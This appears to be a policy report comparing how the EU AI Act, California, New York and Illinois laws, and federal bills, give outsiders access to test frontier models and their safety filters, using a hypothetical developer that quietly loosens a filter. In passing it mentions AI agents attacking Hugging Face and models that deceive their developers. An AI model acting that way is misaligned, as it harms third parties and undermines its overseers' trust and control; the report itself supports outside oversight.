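A law can require companies to publish frameworks and report incidents without causing anyone to test a guardrail. System B's model alone would answer 60 of 1,000 harmful requests, and its filter stops 54 of those answers. Its developer could publish a framework that promises to review safeguards before each release, hold a meeting to do so, and report no incidents because nobody was hurt. The developer would have kept its promise and obeyed the law, but outsiders still wouldn't know how many harmful requests the model answers or how many of those answers the filter stops.

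| Law | Who is covered | What the company must open | To whom | From when | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models | The model, if the Commission asks | The Commission and experts it appoints | August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Developers of very large models; most duties start above $500 million in annual revenue | Framework, release reports, incident reports | The public; the state emergency office | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
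| New York RAISE Act | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | As in California | The public; an office in the Department of Financial Services | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California, plus the materials an auditor reasonably needs | The public; state officials; a private auditor | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

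### The EU's power over the model

Of the four laws, only the EU's clearly gives a public authority access to the model. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether the company obeys the Act, if the company's documents haven't settled the question. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate a risk on a European scale, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.

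The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists what the Commission can demand, including source code, weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. The access may match what the company's own employees have, which, as written, is much more than OpenAI offered its assessors in November. The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging that would record the evaluation. This would help keep the test questions secret, although the Commission would have to trust the company to comply. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

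The Commission chooses the experts. A company can object that an expert isn't independent or qualified, but it can't veto the choice. When judging independence, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. This is a sensible precaution, but it counts against METR and Apollo, which are among the most experienced groups in the field, because they have just signed agreements with OpenAI.

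It is less clear how far the power extends to filters. The regulation covers the elements of "the general-purpose AI model concerned", and a company could argue that a separate classifier is part of the product rather than the model. But the Commission could probably still insist on testing the model without filters, because the regulation forbids constraints that materially impede an evaluation. It could then send the same requests to the public product and compare the counts. The company's argument would matter more if the Commission wanted the filter's threshold or a record of past changes.

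The Commission can fine a company for refusing access alone, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. In urgent cases, the Commission can also keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it finds an apparent breach of the Act and a risk of serious damage.

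The Commission has no schedule for using these powers, though, and Article 92 doesn't require it to evaluate any particular model or publish its findings.

### "Appropriate" access under the Code of Practice

Regular outside testing in the EU depends more on the Code of Practice, which the European Commission calls a "voluntary, practical tool" for meeting the Act's requirements. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) points out that companies can comply with the Act in other ways. The Code's safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

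Companies that sign up to this chapter must have independent external evaluators test their models. The encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes two exemptions. A company can skip the external test if it can't find a qualified evaluator, or if its model is "similarly safe" to one that has already been shown to comply. Similarity depends partly on comparable benchmark scores, which are a weak basis for judging guardrails. For example, System A and System B scored the same on one test but failed under different conditions.

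The evaluators must get "appropriate" access, but the Code doesn't list what that includes. Charnock and colleagues proposed their levels AL1 to AL3 as an interpretation of "appropriate", but no company has to accept it. According to their paper, appropriate access may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or something more innovative. If best practice means what companies usually do, a company could defend a week of chat access by pointing out that its rivals offer no more.

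### California and New York

California's SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Developers of these models with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework on ten subjects, including how they use third parties to assess how well their safeguards work. They only have to describe their approach, so a company that hardly used third parties could say so and comply. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

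These developers must also publish a report before they release a new or "substantially modified" model. The report must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. This gives the public some information about the tests, but the company chooses and runs them.

California requires companies to report incidents within 15 days but defines incidents narrowly. The definition covers loss of control or tampering with the weights that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases such a risk. According to Goyal and colleagues, even the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not trigger mandatory reporting.

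The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of this. It shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours and requires a framework that describes "in detail" how the company handles each subject. Earlier drafts required third-party audits, but the final version dropped them, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that lawmakers also cut the maximum fines by nine-tenths. A first violation can now cost a company $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million. The office that enforces the Act can add reporting and publication requirements, perhaps including notice of changes to filters, but the Act does not clearly let it demand access to a model.

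All three state laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The frameworks therefore don't have to cover most of the edge cases described earlier. For example, the definition excludes guardrail failures that harm people in a suicidal crisis in separate conversations, however many people are harmed in total.

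### The annual audit in Illinois

Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires independent audits, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The state's Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 and its House passed it 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and the governor signed it on 6 July.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The Act also sets some of the independence rules that voluntary agreements leave to the company. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so it can hire a different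 one the next year if it dislikes the findings.

The company must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of what it has published. It can insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no copies. The Act doesn't mention access to the model. Whether an auditor can demand it depends on what the audit has to establish. The audit must determine whether the company has substantially complied with the Act's rules on frameworks and disclosure, including the requirement to follow its own framework.

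How deep the audit goes therefore depends on how the company worded its promises. If System B's developer promised that its filter would stop at least 90% of harmful answers, an auditor could reasonably say that checking this requires testing the system with the filter on and off. If the developer promised only to assess its filter regularly, meeting minutes might be enough evidence. A company can replace a specific promise with a vague one if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days.

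The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. It may redact trade secrets and information that could endanger security or public safety, but must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. The state's emergency agency and attorney general are entitled only to the redacted version. The report must state what kind of information the auditor reviewed, so a careful reader should be able to tell whether anyone tested the model.

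### Proposals in Congress

No federal law requires companies to open to auditors. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

The SAFE AI Act, so far only a discussion draft, would go furthest on access by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. This would give the regulator leverage to get access, since a company that refused might not be approved. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set up evaluations but no binding federal safety standards, so evaluators might have nothing firm to measure a guardrail against.

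None of the three would override stronger state laws. Illinois would let a developer comply by following a federal law instead, but only if that law required audits at least substantially equivalent to those Illinois requires.

### A filter loosened without notice

Suppose System B's filter blocks help with chemical weapons, so all four laws cover it. Customers complain about false alarms, and the developer raises the filter's threshold without telling anyone. The filter now stops 30 of the model's 60 harmful answers instead of 54, so the system answers 30 of every 1,000 harmful requests, five times as many as before, but no serious harm results.

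Under California law, this change isn't an incident, because nobody was hurt and no model deceived its developer. It probably doesn't require a new report either, because the weights haven't changed and each company's framework describes how it decides when a model is "substantially modified". The change would break the law if the framework promised a certain level of protection, or if the company kept advertising the old figures. Outsiders would learn of it only if an employee reported it. An employee who worked on these risks and believed the company had broken the law could tell the attorney general and would be legally protected from retaliation.

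New York's RAISE Act has the same result, except that it doesn't protect whistleblowers. The office that enforces it could close the gap with a rule on filter changes.

In Illinois, starting in 2028, an auditor might find that a developer had loosened its filter, if the developer's framework contained a promise specific enough to check. If the developer loosened the filter right after an audit, the public might have to wait about 13 months for the next report. If the developer tightened it again before the next audit, the auditor might miss the change unless they asked for past settings.

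The EU could find out sooner, but the AI Office would first need a reason to look. A company that has signed the Code must keep its safety report to the Office up to date, and the report might reveal a large change. The Office would then have the power to test the filter, but the public still might not hear about it.

Outsiders are therefore most likely to learn about the change under Illinois's law, but even there it depends on how the company worded its framework. Anthropic announced that it had loosened Fable 5's biology filter, but none of the three state laws clearly required the announcement unless Anthropic's own framework committed it to making one.

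### Whether access should be mandatory

The main argument for a legal duty is that companies narrow voluntary access when it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic dropped a planned check of its computing budget midway through METR's assessment, and Apollo complained that OpenAI had restricted it to part of one model's training. Publishing more information can't replace access because, as Brundage and colleagues argue, many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. They point out that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors and potential buyers under controlled terms. A legal duty would also be fairer, since a company that opens its records voluntarily takes on burdens that its rivals avoid.

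Charnock and colleagues warn that outside evaluations take up staff time and can disrupt release schedules. This is a real objection, though probably not a decisive one for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A new version of Fable comes out every ten to twelve weeks, so an evaluation of 20 working days, or four weeks, before each release would take up at least a third of that time. Much of the work could run alongside the company's own tests.

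The trade-secret objection is strong for weights and training methods but weaker for test results. Goyal and colleagues note that even ordinary customers can work out features of a model or train a rival on its answers, so refusing auditors doesn't keep a model's secrets entirely safe. Supervised rooms and enclaves reduce the risk that audits add, and Illinois explicitly allows on-site review.

The shortage of auditors may be harder to solve. Few organisations can test a frontier model well, and many of those have worked with the companies they would audit. A strict conflict-of-interest rule could exclude the most capable auditors, while a lax one would let companies hire auditors with close ties to them. Illinois also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which hardly exist yet for AI safety. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme and a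 body to oversee the auditors, like the one that supervises American accounting firms. The 2028 start date leaves a little over a year to set up either.

They also worry that audits could become a "checkbox exercise", and the state laws add to that risk. A company can be fined for breaking its own framework, so the company with the most specific promises is the easiest to catch. Its lawyers have good reason to make the next version vaguer, which would leave the auditor with less to check. Annual audits would also miss releases, since a company moving at Anthropic's recent pace would release four or five versions of a model between audits. A minimum test set in law would deal with the incentive to be vague. For instance, a law could require every audit to count harmful answers with the filters on and off, and to repeat the count after any major change to a filter. The company wouldn't have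 to hand over its weights, and a small team could run the test in days.
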